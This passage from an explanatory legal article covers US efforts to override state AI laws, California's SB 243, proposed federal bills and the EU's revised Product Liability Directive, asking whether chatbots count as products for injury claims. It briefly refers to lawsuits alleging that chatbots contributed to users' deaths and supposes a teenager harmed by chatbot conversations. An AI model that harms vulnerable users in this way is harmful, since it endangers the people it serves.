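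Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first.

### Attempts to override state law

Some federal politicians want to limit state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directing officials to draft a national law to replace many of them.

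Supporters of overriding state AI laws say companies cannot reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents answer that an override without strong national rules would remove protections and not replace them. The executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 243 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. Under the order, the proposed national law should not override state protections for children. That might save SB 243's rules for minors but not its rules for adults, who have brought many of the suits against OpenAI.

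The consumer protection and injury laws behind the current lawsuits are less exposed to federal override because they apply to every industry. Congress could still override them for AI companies if it said so clearly.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than the US towards settling by statute whether software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or on a company's remote computers, and its explanatory text confirms that this includes AI systems. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service because people use it online would therefore be weak in the EU.

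The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A diagnosed psychosis or depression that needed treatment could qualify, but ordinary distress or loneliness would not. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on each country's own law.

Injured people do not have to prove carelessness. They must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

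- A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.
- A company cannot use its contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

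Suppose a French teenager develops a serious mental illness after months of conversations with a chatbot released in 2027. The family could ask for the chats and the company's safety tests. If experts still could not trace the harmful replies to a particular training decision, the court might presume a defect. But suicide and mental illness cases are often difficult medically as well as technically, and the family would still need evidence that the chatbot probably caused the harm.

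The directive keeps some of the distinction Conway drew between an app and its ideas. Its explanatory text says that information is not a product and that the rules should not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. A chatbot company could argue that a harmful reply is information. The family would answer that it is suing over the software that generated the reply. A European court may have to choose between the two descriptions, much as Conway did.

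While the EU was drafting the rules, businesses objected that the presumptions would encourage weak claims and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. Consumer groups wanted the burden of proof to shift entirely to companies. Because the directive works through national laws, families in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for their legislature to act before they can rely on all of it.

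### Which questions the laws would answer

Of these measures, only the AI LEAD Act and the EU directive would decide whether chatbot software is a product.

| Measure | Is a chatbot a product? | Can an injured person sue under it? | Does the claimant still have to prove causation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, in force | Does not say | Yes | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act, proposed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GUARD Act, proposed | Does not say | No | Not for a public penalty |
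| EU directive, from 9 December 2026 | Yes, but information is not | Yes, under national law | Yes, with help from presumptions |

None of them could settle the First Amendment question, which only the courts can answer. They also come too late for many of the people already suing. SB 243 imposed no duties until 2026, after Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Sewell Setzer had died. The EU directive does not cover a chatbot on the market by 9 December, although a company that substantially modifies one later may bring it under the new rules. For the families in the San Francisco proceeding, Judge Schulman and the California appeal courts will have to decide whether the chatbot counts as a product, unless OpenAI settles first.
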